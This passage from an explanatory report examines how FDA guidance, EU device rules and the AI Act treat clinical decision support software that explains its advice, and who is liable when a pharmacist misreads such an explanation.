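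Better evidence was available, including the Australian experiment in which medical students followed false alarms, but none of it compared single answers with lists. Later studies give little support for lists. Physicians treating difficult sepsis cases did no better with several options than with one recommendation, and radiologists often followed the first of five suggested diagnoses. FDA had good reason to drop its preference for lists, but that does not mean single answers are safe.

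Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) says the new wording on how the software works softens the transparency requirements. FDA now also wants developers to avoid information overload and put the facts most relevant to the decision first. That may make clinicians less likely to skip the software's reasons, but it could also lead a developer to hide a minor fact that counts against the recommendation.

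The revision also removed an example that resembled the opioid risk scores. In 2022, FDA had listed as a device software that identifies possible opioid addiction from prescription patterns and other data. Removing that example leaves open the question raised by the petition against NarxCare.

### Applying the test to three tools

Clinicians can easily review the basis for a fixed-rule interaction alert. FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions, allergies and contraindications, as long as clinicians can review the basis for them. It recommends that the alert prominently display its source, such as the drug's official labelling, and link to an up-to-date copy. A pharmacist can then compare the rule with the source and the patient's record. She may not, since clinicians override most such alerts, but the exemption doesn't depend on her doing so.

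A trained model that recommends "confirm" or "reject" and shows feature importance is much harder to classify. Its inputs would probably qualify if they were ordinary diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. But the model gives a single recommendation, and FDA has not explained how developers should determine when only one option is clinically appropriate. Even a correct "reject" often leaves several choices, such as a lower dose, a different drug or a new blood test.

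It is also unclear whether this model meets the review condition. FDA describes a trained model that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and fails the condition because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, describe the training and test data in enough detail, or show which variables most influenced the recommendation. A feature importance chart would address only the last of these problems. A developer who also disclosed the inputs and adequately described the data could argue that the model meets the condition.

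But FDA's example does not specify whether a global explanation is enough or clinicians need a local one. The UK clinician who asked whether to screen prescriptions only on blood results had seen the key variables in a global chart and still misunderstood them. FDA also expects recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources. It is unclear whether a hospital's past pharmacist interventions, which the South Korean model was trained on, would count.

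A language model that writes a medication review raises further problems. The current guidance mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation, and Covington notes that it does not settle how generative AI could meet the conditions. FDA accepts, in some cases, software that drafts a treatment plan for a professional to review, revise and finalise, but its example is a plan for patients with cognitive impairment. A review of 15 medicines may contain many separate instructions. The sample answer in the NHS study's prompt, "Stop verapamil immediately", is a treatment directive, but a clinician might have several safer ways to act on the underlying concern.

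Links to guidelines and to passages in the patient's record would help a pharmacist review the advice. But FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its advice. The guidance does not resolve whether checkable facts alone would satisfy the review condition. A developer that built its product on another company's model may also be unable to describe the training data.

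In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering stricter rules for devices that are more autonomous or clinically important. The agency has also suggested a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians are trained, in which a device would take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. This would test the software directly instead of relying only on clinicians to review its reasons.

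The paper sets no policy, and it concerns software that is already a device, so it doesn't settle which language-model tools are exempt. FDA had received hundreds of comments by November, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### The European Union's duties on developers and hospitals

European law treats even interaction alerts differently. In the *Snitem* case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The software is not exempt just because a pharmacist can see the rule behind an alert.

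Under the current device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally belongs in Class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an independent body. The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs this assessment. The trained model and the language model would probably be high-risk, but simple rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,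 training and authority.

These duties come closer to requiring understanding than the American exemption does, and they make the hospital partly responsible. They still don't require proof that clinicians catch errors. A hospital could train its pharmacists and authorize them to overrule the software, but leave them too little time to do so.

The duties also don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular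 level.

Further changes are likely. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would have moved medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The EU's governments and Parliament rejected that move in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the July regulation lets the Commission limit some duties, including those on transparency and human oversight, where device law offers at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

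Parliament's health committee returned to the subject on 3 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements duplicated between the AI Act and device law. It also wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, not yet law.

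Lawyers disagree about how much another part of the Commission's proposal would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes lower risk classes for some software, which would no longer need outside assessment. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the changes as modest, with almost all medical device software expected to remain in at least Class IIa. This matters for explanations because an AI device that no longer needed outside assessment would generally also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

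The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act would rarely help a patient whose prescription a pharmacist has rejected. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical devices as a category. The right also belongs to the patient, so it does not ensure that the pharmacist understood the software's reasons when rejecting the prescription.

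### Who answers for a misread reason

A pharmacist might take the bar for kidney clearance as proof that the 72-year-old's kidneys are working well and confirm a dose that causes a serious bleed. The American exemption would not determine who is responsible for the harm, because it only determines whether the software is a device.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 that makes physicians responsible for how they use AI. A physician who follows a recommendation should be able to justify doing so, and one who departs from it should document why. Having to justify agreement discourages blind acceptance, but if only disagreement has to be documented, a busy doctor has a reason to agree with the software.

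Pharmacists can't simply defer to the prescriber. Federal rules on controlled drugs make the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and give the pharmacist who fills the prescription a "corresponding responsibility". The rules make no exception for a pharmacist who relied on a risk score.

The pharmacy may also be liable. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a pharmacy chain had advertised that its computer system could detect harmful drug interactions, but it dispensed a drug that interacted with a patient's antidepressant. A Michigan appeals court held that the chain had taken on a duty to use the system with care by introducing and advertising it. The case is only a partial guide because it involved interaction checking rather than a misread AI explanation.

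In a negligence claim, a court would usually ask what a reasonably careful pharmacist would have done. If the screen clearly showed that the kidney test was eight months old and the pharmacist didn't act on it, that would count against her. If the date was missing from the screen but easy to find in the record, she might still be at fault, but so might the developer who left it out or the hospital that chose the software. If the software had wrongly described the test as recent, her defense would be stronger, though a court could still ask whether she should have checked the date.

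An explanation can therefore make a clinician's legal position worse, because the developer can argue that it gave her the means to catch the mistake. Evidence that many competent pharmacists misread the same chart would weaken that argument. Such evidence could matter particularly in the European Union, where member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software. Under these rules, a patient can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was negligent, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product.
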